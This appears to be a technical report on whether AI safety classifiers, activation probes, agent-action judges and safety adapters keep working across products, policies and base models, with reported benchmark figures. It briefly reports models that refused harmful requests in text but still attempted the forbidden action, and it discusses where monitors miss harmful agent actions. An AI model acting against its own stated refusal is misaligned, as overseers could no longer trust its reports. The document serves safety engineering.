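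There is less evidence about languages other than English. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers in 14 languages and found that they did about as well as the models they came from, but the test used general-knowledge questions in a chat. OpenAI didn't measure whether the classifiers label content correctly in languages such as Swahili or Bengali. A team working in those languages would have to label some of its own content to check the classifiers' accuracy.

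### The share of harmful traffic

Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Two products use it with the same threshold, and each receives 100,000 messages:

| | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 20 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 4,750 |
| Wrong flags | 999 | 950 |
| Precision | About 9% | About 83% |

The number of wrong flags is almost the same, but the second product has 50 times as many harmful messages to find. In general, if a share $p$ of the traffic is harmful, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, then

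$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

To reach 83% precision without losing recall, the first product would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the original. Raising the threshold would lower recall somewhat, so each site's operators have to set their own threshold based on the site's traffic and how many wrong flags they can tolerate.

Some classifiers adapt to a new threshold much better than others. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) compared its classifier with seven other open models on 7,533 English requests and responses. When each model could flag up to 10% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 88.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, caught 87.3%. When the limit was 5%, Iris caught 78.6% and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a stricter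 threshold discards many correct flags along with the wrong ones.

Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations. The false-positive rate is the easier error rate to measure, because most ordinary traffic is harmless. If a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Checking a rate as low as 0.02% would take tens of thousands of messages.

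### The rules to be enforced

Content policies also differ between products. A medical service may allow explicit descriptions of injuries that a children's game would block. A classifier trained on the game's policy would wrongly flag those descriptions at the medical service, even if it applied the game's rules perfectly.

Ovalle and colleagues found a similar problem with public benchmarks. Two language models checked the benchmark labels against Iris's policy, and both disagreed with about 16% of them. The benchmarks counted most of these items as harmful, but Iris's policy allowed them. Removing the items whose labels both models disputed raised Iris's average F1 on requests from 81.6% to 94.1%. The filtering may have favoured models that judged content as the two checkers did, but a gain this large suggests that much of the apparent error was disagreement about the rules.

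The training data can also tie a classifier to one level of strictness. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained each image classifier on one of five policy levels and tested it on all five. After supervised fine-tuning on one extreme level, a classifier labeled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same data gave better results, so the training method matters as well as the labels. A related benchmark, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), tests whether a classifier changes its decision about an image when a new policy requires it.

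### Reading the policy at run time

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard take the policy as input along with the content, so they don't need retraining for new rules. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, reason about how the policy applies and return both a decision and their written reasoning, which the developer can compare.

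OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI made the two public models by applying the same approach to its gpt-oss models.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once. A model got credit for an item only if its labels were right under every policy. The 120b model got 46.3% of items right and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the gpt-oss models they were built from. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released, reached 52.2%.

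These figures look low partly because the scoring is strict. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right on only 47% of items. The test shows that the extra training helped, but it reveals little about how often either model would be wrong under a single policy.

OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The Iris comparison supports this. Iris learned its policy from 60,361 labelled records and 106,978 more scored by a larger model. Its F1 on requests was 88.8%, compared with 74.7% and 76.5% for the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which received the same policy as a prompt. The gap on responses was over 20 points. Reflection AI built both Iris and the benchmark,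 which may have helped its classifier. On the filtered public benchmarks, the gap on requests was smaller, at 5.5 to 7.9 points.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In the Iris comparison, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model generated an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest effort setting, while Iris generated none. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should review. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

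OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach when a harm is new or changing, when the rules are subtle, or when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. Such a developer can start with a written policy, then train a dedicated classifier once the rules have settled and there are enough labelled examples.

### Policies published as prompts

Developers can also share the policies that a classifier reads at run time. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on what to cover and how to handle borderline cases.

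Developers can use the prompts with other reasoning models, translate them or change the rules. OpenAI published them through ROOST's Model Community, where others can suggest changes or add policies. The company describes the prompts as a starting point and says they don't reflect all of its internal policies. A developer who uses the prompts unchanged would therefore not have the same protection as ChatGPT.

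Two classifiers can also enforce the same policy differently. In the Iris comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 4.8% of safe requests and Shieldstral flagged 17.4%, although both received the same 14-category policy. A team that changes the classifier but keeps the prompt still needs to test the combination and adjust its threshold.

### Training a classifier to follow different policies

CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter classifier from the company Zentropi, also reads a policy at run time but answers with a single token instead of written reasoning. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained it on policies that contradict one another. One hate-speech policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. The same post can be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another, so the model can't learn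 a fixed definition of hate speech and has to read the policy.

For each subject, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, it also made small changes to definitions, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 versions of a policy, each with its own labels for the same content.

The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. As a check, a language model reworded each policy without changing its meaning, and a labelling tool applied both versions to the same content. People reviewed the items whose labels differed and revised the policy, repeating this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A developer could use the same check to find ambiguous wording before giving a policy to any classifier.

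Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on content and policy versions that it had not seen in training. These are some of its F1 scores, with those of GPT-4o and two guard models that have fixed categories:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own data | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos benchmark | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
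| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | Not reported | 52% |

On sexual content, all of Llama Guard's flags were correct, but it caught only 43% of violations. This would be expected if its definition of sexual content were narrower than the test policies' definition. CoPE's advantage almost disappeared on Ethos, the external benchmark, so its lead on the team's own data may partly come from training on that style of policy.

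The unseen policies were also variations on the ones used in training, so they don't show how CoPE would handle an entirely new subject. The tests used only US English, and the training avoided rules that depend on whether a statement is true or what its author intended. A shop that wants to find fake reviews, which is one of OpenAI's suggested uses for gpt-oss-safeguard, would need to test CoPE carefully before relying on it.

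Zentropi has since built CoPE-B-A4B on a newer base model. According to ROOST, it suits a different stage of moderation from slower reasoning classifiers, and its long context lets teams use their policies without shortening them. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a further version that answers questions about several policies in one pass. This version scored 0.766 on the company's own measure of how well a model follows changes in policy, up from 0.634 for CoPE-B-A4B. But Zentropi also says that no calibration suits every platform, because each has different data. Each site therefore still has to set its own threshold, even with a classifier that reads the policy.

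### Agent actions

An agent is an assistant that can act through other software, for example by running commands or querying a database. A text classifier can read a record of these actions, but it may have been trained only on conversations. A classifier that checks only the agent's replies can miss harmful actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that six leading models sometimes refused a harmful request in text but still attempted the forbidden action.

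Even when a chat classifier sees the actions, its accuracy can fall sharply. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It wrongly blocked about 10% of the harmless items in each.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested classifiers on agent records and on two benchmarks that supply their own policy rules. They also trained a new classifier, UniGuard, from the smallest Generative Qwen3Guard. The scores are F1:

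| Classifier | Built for | Agent records (ATBench) | Policy rules (PolicyGuardBench) | Policy rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Chat | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy rules | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | All three | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

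Qwen3Guard scored between 66% and 86% on eight ordinary chat tests, so its poor results on agent records came from the change of setting. PolicyGuard did best on the benchmark closest to its training but failed on ATBench. A developer who chose either classifier based on its score in the setting it was built for could end up with almost no protection for an agent.

To train UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rewrote each in several forms, including a conversation, an agent record and a record of several agents working together. Part of the training taught the model to represent all forms of a case similarly, and without it the average F1 on the three benchmarks was 20.5 points lower. On chat, UniGuard's scores stayed within about one point of the original Qwen3Guard's.

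The training also made UniGuard's confidence more reliable. On the three new benchmarks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 to 49 points for Qwen3Guard and 6 to 10 points for UniGuard. This matters for products that block high-confidence violations and send uncertain cases to people, because an overconfident classifier sends too few of its mistakes for review.

UniGuard is a good example of starting from published weights, since the team needed only a modest amount of new data. But language models wrote the agent records, and real agents may behave less predictably. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard would handle new tools or new kinds of harm.

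Another option is to have a general-purpose language model judge each action before it happens. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the judge's accuracy depends on which company supplies the model. On 189 realistic actions that were not used to write the system's rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were correct 85.2% and 84.1% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was correct 83.6% of the time. Fixed rules, such as lists of dangerous commands, were correct on only 48.1% of these actions, compared with 95.4% of an earlier set of 630. The rules failed mainly on commands that could be harmless or harmful depending on their purpose.

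The judges were similarly accurate, but they weren't interchangeable. In one arrangement, a judge could override the fixed rules only when its confidence passed a threshold. Yang found that the GPT judge needed a stricter threshold than the Claude judges because it flagged ambiguous actions more readily. GPT-5.5 also flagged 6.9% of harmless actions in the 189-action test, while Sonnet flagged none. The reported percentages imply only 58 harmless actions, so the difference is four actions.

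The experiment changed the judge but kept the actions the same, so it is better evidence about replacing a classifier than about using one with a different agent. The actions also came from prepared collections, not a live product.

### Detectors that read activations

Some detectors read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They can be very cheap, because the monitored model has already computed the activations, but each works with one particular model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a simple version, called a linear probe:

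$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Here $S$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ in one layer, and $w$ is a list of learned weights. For each token, the probe multiplies $x_j$ and $w$ entry by entry and adds up the products, then it averages these sums over the text. Like a steering vector, $w$ fits the activations of one model, so it would give a meaningless score on another model unless someone could map the activations of one to those of the other.

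*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* shows how much a safety classifier's performance can depend on the model it monitors. Its method, HERALD, learns a direction in each layer that separates harmful prompts from safe ones, then tracks how closely a new prompt follows those directions from layer to layer. The researchers trained HERALD separately for four models, and its average F1 on eight benchmarks ranged from 84.7% with Qwen3 8B to 89.3% with OLMo 2 7B. The best text classifier in the comparison scored 87.8%, whichever of the four models it protected. It beat every version of HERALD on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

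A detector trained for the model it monitors can do much better on a specialised task. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a validation set. In the final test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages, so its advantage may come partly from the training data and not just the activations.

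Activation detectors can also fail when only the traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging can dilute the signal from a small harmful passage. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens did better. In another test, a probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text of the uncertain 8%. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margin was uncertain. A developer could therefore use a portable text classifier as a second check on a probe that works with only one model.

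Publishing a probe's weights mainly helps people who run the same model themselves. The labelled text is easier to reuse. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on records written by other models, which they ran through Beam to collect its activations. A developer with another model could do the same with a published dataset. The resulting probe would still enforce the policy behind the labels, so a different policy would require new labels and retraining.

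## Does a safety adapter work on another base model?

A safety adapter can keep working when its base model changes, but only if the new model descends from the same weights. Loading it into a model from another family either fails outright or has unpredictable effects. The evidence covers three kinds of change. A developer may fine-tune a copy of the original model for a new task, the model's maker may train the original further and release a later checkpoint, or the developer may switch to a model that was pretrained separately. Even models with the same brand name can be pretrained separately, as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B were.

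### Why an adapter fits one model

At any rank, a LoRA adapter's product $BA$ has the same shape as the weight matrix it modifies. Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden size of 4,096 and Qwen2.5-7B has a hidden size of 3,584, so an adapter for one can't be added to the other.

Matching shapes can be worse than mismatched ones, because nothing visibly fails. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and the same layer dimensions, so software can add one model's adapter to the other without an error. But the two models started pretraining from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect position 10 in one model's activations to carry the same information as position 10 in the other's.

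Two models that behave identically can still need different adapters. Suppose someone swaps positions 1 and 2 of a model's hidden state throughout the network, reordering the rows and columns of every weight matrix to match. The new model gives exactly the same answers as the old one, but an adapter that encouraged refusals by raising position 1 would now raise whatever used to be in position 2.

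Some adapters come with a gate that also depends on the model. In *CLEAR*, the gate is a small network that reads the model's hidden states and sets the adapter's strength for each prompt. With the adapter and gate, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 32.3% to 0.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained a separate adapter and gate for Gemma-2-2B-it. On a model it wasn't trained for, the gate might leave the adapter off for dangerous prompts even if the adapter itself worked.

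*Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that when developers retire a base model and replace it, they normally have to retrain its adapters or discard them.

### Fine-tuned copies of the same model

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless task can weaken its refusals, so a company that fine-tunes often may have to repair its model's safety each time. *SafeGene* tests whether a developer can extract the repair once and reuse it.

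The researchers copy a safety-trained model and slightly damage the copy's safety training. They attach a LoRA adapter to every layer of the damaged copy and train these adapters to restore the original's safe replies, mixing in harmless examples to protect general ability. Then they compare how strongly each layer responds to harmful and harmless prompts, and keep only the adapters for the layers where the two responses differ most. On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 70% of the adapters worked best.

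The adapters that remain are called safety vectors. A developer adds them to each fine-tuned copy of the model as follows:

$$W_\ell' = W_\ell + \alpha_\ell\, B_\ell A_\ell$$

The matrices $B_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ stay fixed. The developer adjusts only $\alpha_\ell$, a single number for each layer $\ell$, using a few safety examples from the new task.

The researchers tested this on five models. They fine-tuned four copies of each, for classifying news, judging sentiment, recognising whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. These are the average attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts:

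| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With safety vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |

Average accuracy on the four tasks was about 90.1% with or without the vectors. The safety gain was smallest on Llama-3-8B, at 4.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning had damaged that model less than the Qwen models, which left less to repair, but this can't fully explain the smaller gain, because fine-tuning hardly affected GLM-4-9B and the vectors still halved its attack success rate.

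Most of the benefit came from reusing the vectors unchanged. On one set of harmful prompts, the fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 49.6%. Adding the vectors with every $\alpha_\ell$ left at 1 reduced it to 36.0%, and adjusting the $\alpha_\ell$ values reduced it to 34.6%. Published vectors could therefore help a developer who has no safety data for the new task.

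The absolute attack success rates depend heavily on which model judges the replies. The main judge, a moderation model called Beaver-dam-7B, classified about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B copies' replies as successful attacks. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, classified only 80 in a sample of 2,400 as successful, or about 3%. After the researchers added the vectors, the second judge's count fell to 11, and the main judge's rate also fell.

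*SafeGene* describes its vectors as reusable within a model family, but the researchers extracted a new set for each of the five models. They never applied vectors from one of these models to another, not even between the two sizes of Qwen2.5. The experiment is good evidence that the vectors can be reused on fine-tuned copies of the same model, but it doesn't show whether they work on a different base model.

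### From a base model to its post-trained version

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters on base models, then added them, with no further training, to the assistants that the models' makers had built from those base models. This is known as zero-shot transfer.

The training data contained no harmful requests. Claude Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic, wrote about 18,000 documents based on the constitution that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude models to have. Some were conversations in which a user asks for advice on a difficult decision, and others were stories about an AI character that follows the constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja also made a control corpus of similar size in almost the same way, but based it on a handbook about careful work that didn't discuss values.

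They trained one adapter on each corpus and subtracted the control adapter from the constitution adapter:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

$C$ stands for the constitution corpus and $K$ for the control corpus. Both adapters pick up the style and format of the generated documents, which can disturb a model's safety training. Subtracting the control adapter removes much of what the two share and leaves more of what is specific to the constitution. Subtracting one rank-4 adapter from another gives an adapter of at most rank 8, with about 426,000 numbers for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. An operator can raise or lower $\alpha$ while the model is in use.

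These are the results for the post-trained Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs:

| Measure | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of four single-message attacks | 35% | 4% |
| Success rate of two multi-turn attacks | 97% | 67% |
| Simulated email agent leaks information | 39% | 3% |
| Refusal score on harmless prompts (XSTest) | 5% | 24% |
| Coding tasks passed | 46% | 25% |
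| Correct tool calls | 78% | 64% |
| General knowledge questions | 74% | 70% |

The adapter's 30-point gain against multi-turn attacks was about four times the gain from a simple refusal steering vector, but two-thirds of those attacks still succeeded. Lowet and Kurzeja call the side effects moderate. For a coding assistant they would be severe, since the adapter nearly halved the share of coding tasks the model passed. With a variant that changes activations instead of weights, the model lost only about 8 points on coding and was nearly as well protected against multi-turn attacks, but the effect on refusals of harmless prompts was about as bad as with the weight-based version.

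The three training runs also gave quite different adapters. The refusal score on harmless prompts was 12% with one and 40% with another. Someone who downloads an adapter gets the result of one run, so they need to test that file instead of relying on a published average. If it refuses too much, they can lower $\alpha$, but this also reduces protection.

To test whether transfer itself did any harm, Lowet and Kurzeja trained other adapters directly on the post-trained models. The differences were small and inconsistent. The directly trained adapters did better against multi-turn attacks, especially on Qwen, but often reduced capability more, partly because they were more likely to refuse coding tasks. Post-training had evidently left enough of the base model's internal organisation intact for the transferred adapters to keep working.

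This is encouraging for anyone who publishes an adapter for a base model, because several assistants may be built on that model. However, a company's next generation of models often comes from a new pretraining run, and transferring an old adapter to it would then pose the same problem as transferring one from another model family.

Lowet and Kurzeja used the same documents to train new adapters for each of four model families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron. They had no base checkpoint for Nemotron, so they trained its adapter on the post-trained model. The effects outside Qwen were generally similar, though somewhat smaller and more variable. They never moved an adapter between families. A developer who uses Gemma could therefore benefit from the documents but not from the finished Qwen adapter.

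### Weight corrections and their effects

Even on a single base model, a safety correction made for one adapter may not suit another. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters that specialise a base model in a field such as medicine or law. People download many such adapters from public sites, often without knowing whether their training included safety data.

The researchers trained these adapters in pairs, one only on data about its field and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first adapter's weight changes from the second's gives the correction that safety training produced. They compared the corrections for eight fields using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

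On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction that makes a medical adapter safe looks almost unrelated to the one that makes a legal adapter safe. The mean similarity between corrections for different fields was 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30. An adapter and its own safety-trained partner had a mean similarity of 0.207, though this figure isn't strictly comparable because it measures the adapters' whole weight changes rather than corrections.

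The effects on activations were much more alike than the changes to the weights. Arazzi and colleagues first found a direction in the base model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. When they repaired an adapter, activations moved 36.7 units along this direction for harmful prompts but only 6.1 for harmless questions. Quite different changes to the weights can apparently lead to the same kind of change in what the model computes.

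Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction can repair every adapter. Their comparisons give this some support, since three existing methods that rely on a fixed estimate of the safe direction removed only 14% to 25% of the initial attack success. But the low similarity doesn't prove this by itself, because two corrections can point in different directions and both work. One of the researchers' own methods changed adapters in a direction with a similarity of only 0.10 to the correction from safety training, yet it cut attack success by more than 20 points on all seven base models they tested.

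*SafeGene* also shows that one set of weight changes can help several fine-tuned copies of a model. Its task was probably easier, though, because that model already refused harmful requests, whereas Arazzi and colleagues used base models with no refusals to restore.

The paper's own solution, neural weight translation, is a network trained on the paired adapters. It takes an unsafe adapter's weights and returns a repaired version. The final system combines two translators, one that preserves the adapter's expertise and one that changes the adapter more, and chooses the mix separately for each weight matrix. Across the seven base models, average attack success fell from about 70% to 13%, and answers to harmless questions stayed about 88% similar to the unrepaired adapter's. Running the translator requires no safety data or further training.

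However, the translator is itself a trained artifact that fits only one base model. Each of its parts handles matrices of one shape, so Arazzi and colleagues trained a new translator for every base model. They trained it only on adapters of rank 32, and the translator leaves an adapter of any other rank unchanged unless the user first converts it to rank 32.

The safety adapter was much less effective on adapters made by other people. On 14 adapters from the public site Hugging Face, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, with 12 of the 14 improving. Five of the adapters were made for instruction-tuned models, but the researchers ran them on base models, so the test doesn't show how those five would behave on their intended models.

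### Converting an adapter's weights

A developer who has changed model family could try to convert the old adapter instead of training a new one. *Cross-LoRA* describes a way to do this using only the weights, with no training data. The method finds the directions in which each model's matrices act most strongly, aligns the old model's directions with the new model's, and uses this alignment to convert the adapter. The paper reports strong transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

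Results from image generators are a reason for more caution. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) used a similar kind of projection to move adapters that teach a model a painting style. Images stayed consistent when the adapter moved between variants of one model, but differed more when it moved to another model. The researchers suggest that differences in architecture and incomplete transfer caused this. Incomplete transfer matters more for a safety adapter than for a painting style because it lets some harmful requests through, so a developer would have to test the converted adapter's refusals before using it.

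Other methods need more than the finished adapter, and *GRAFT* (2026) discusses two. Trans-LoRA uses synthetic examples to train a new adapter on the new model to imitate the old one. LoRA-X can convert an adapter directly, but only if its makers trained it under a special constraint from the start. Imposing the constraint afterwards would require retraining on the original data, which were never public for several of the adapters in the GRAFT study. *GRAFT* instead uses the old adapter as a starting point for training on the new model. The published weights save the developer some work, but the developer still needs training data.

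### Mapping activations from one model to another

Since different weight changes can have similar effects on activations, it may be easier to move a safety direction than a set of weights. To do this, a developer runs the same harmless texts through both models and records the activations at a chosen layer of each. If $a_S$ is the source model's activation for a text and $a_R$ is the receiving model's, the developer fits a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ so that

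$$a_R \approx M a_S + b$$

The matrix then converts a safety direction $d_S$ from the source model into one for the receiving model:

$$d_R = \frac{M d_S}{\lVert M d_S \rVert}$$

A direction is a difference between two activations, and the map adds the same $b$ to both, so the offset cancels. The models can have different widths. For example, $M$ could turn the source direction $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 3, 4)$, and dividing by its length, 5, gives $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Fitting the map requires no harmful examples for the receiving model, which is useful if that model rarely misbehaves or if the developer can't legally keep such material.

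In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models that can call software tools. In three smaller models, they found directions associated with tool calls that carry out a harmful request. They mapped each direction into a larger model from the same family and subtracted it during generation. The share of responses with an unsafe call fell by 35.15 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B, whose direction came from the 8-billion-parameter version, and by 7.65 points in Ministral-3-14B. Random directions of the same strength changed the rate by at most 1.63 points in the larger models, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result for Llama.

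The researchers did not run this test on the third pair, from Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.5-27B. Neither model proposed a suitable tool call in any of the 340 responses meant for choosing the suppression strength, so there were no such calls to reduce.

The size of the improvement in Llama-3.1-70B is uncertain too. It ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on which language model judged the calls, and no humans checked the labels. Bonás and colleagues also found that the mapped directions had no consistent advantage over directions estimated in the larger model itself. The map needed only harmless texts, but they tuned the intervention's strength on the larger model's responses to harmful requests. A developer who did the same would need some harmful test prompts as well as access to the larger model's activations.

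In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) moved safety directions from language models into image and video generators. They estimated a safety direction from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless texts. The table gives results for two image generators, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source. FID measures how far generated images are from a reference set, and lower is better.

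| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe images | Flux1-Schnell: FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe images | Z-Image-Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
| Estimated in the generator | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| From Llama, flexible linear map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |
| From Llama, rigid map | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |

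With the flexible linear map, the transferred direction reduced unsafe images nearly as well as one estimated in the generator from unsafe prompts, and image quality fell by almost the same amount. The rigid map, which can rotate the source activations but not stretch them, scored better on safety. But on Z-Image-Turbo it more than doubled the FID, and some of its apparent success may come from degrading the images, since even a random direction reduced unsafe images on that model by almost half.

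The models were also more similar than they appear, because Poppi and colleagues added the direction to the part of each generator that processes the text prompt, which in Z-Image-Turbo is a Qwen3 language model. The experiment therefore shows transfer between separately trained models that process text, which is the case that matters for assistants, but it measures unsafe pictures rather than refusals.

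Choosing which layers to connect is also difficult. Many methods pair layers at the same relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 20 of 40. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to learn the correspondence for 42 source-target pairs drawn from seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They found that each target layer corresponded to a band of neighbouring source layers, and that restricting it to a single source layer made the match worse.

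Sudakov and colleagues also used their maps to convert a new model's activations into the form a tool expected, rather than converting the tool for the new model. A probe that detects hallucinations in one model could then work with another, and they transferred a steering intervention the same way. A similar map might let developers keep using an activation-based safety detector, which otherwise works with only one model, when they change models. Fitting the map requires running both models on the same texts, so a team that publishes a probe or steering vector should identify the exact checkpoint and layer it came from. If that checkpoint is no longer available, later users can't fit a map to use the tool with another model.

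## Does a published recipe reproduce the component?

When finished weights don't suit a new base model, the usual advice is to retrain from the recipe. A recipe reproduces a component's general effect more reliably than its exact behaviour. Repeat runs on one base model tend to shift behaviour in the same direction, but their scores on a safety test can differ by several points. Changing the base model can alter even which values a reward model scores highly. A team working only from a paper will probably build something different.

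### Repeat runs on one base model

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public datasets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, neither of which contained safety questions. They fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then measured each model's harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

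In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, which means the second model fulfilled about 40 more of the 440 requests. The seed probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the models wrote their responses at a temperature of 0.7, where the same model can answer the same request differently.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness for both models on both datasets, so one run would have been enough to show that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Finer comparisons were less reliable. Llama was more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed might have concluded the opposite.

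These were ordinary fine-tunes, not safety components, but safety components can vary just as visibly. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters, for example, differed in how often they made the model refuse harmless prompts.

A recipe can reproduce one behaviour reliably but not another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, but their average accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the shares of their answers that lacked the requested final line were 10%, 41% and 3%. Since the models always chose the most likely next token, all of this variation came from training.

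The researchers ran this test only after they had built five more datasets to fix an apparent accuracy problem. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds.

They also worked out how many runs a fair comparison would take. If results from a single recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a team that wants a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between two recipes, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

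$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each. With the standard deviation of 4.4 points from the Greek runs, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs of each recipe and a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. The same formula applies to an outsider who wants to know whether a rerun matches the original. If the original developer and the outsider each train once, their results could differ by as much as 12 points without giving much reason to think that anything had gone wrong. This is a rough guide, since three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and two good runs with one bad one look more like an occasional failure than steady noise.

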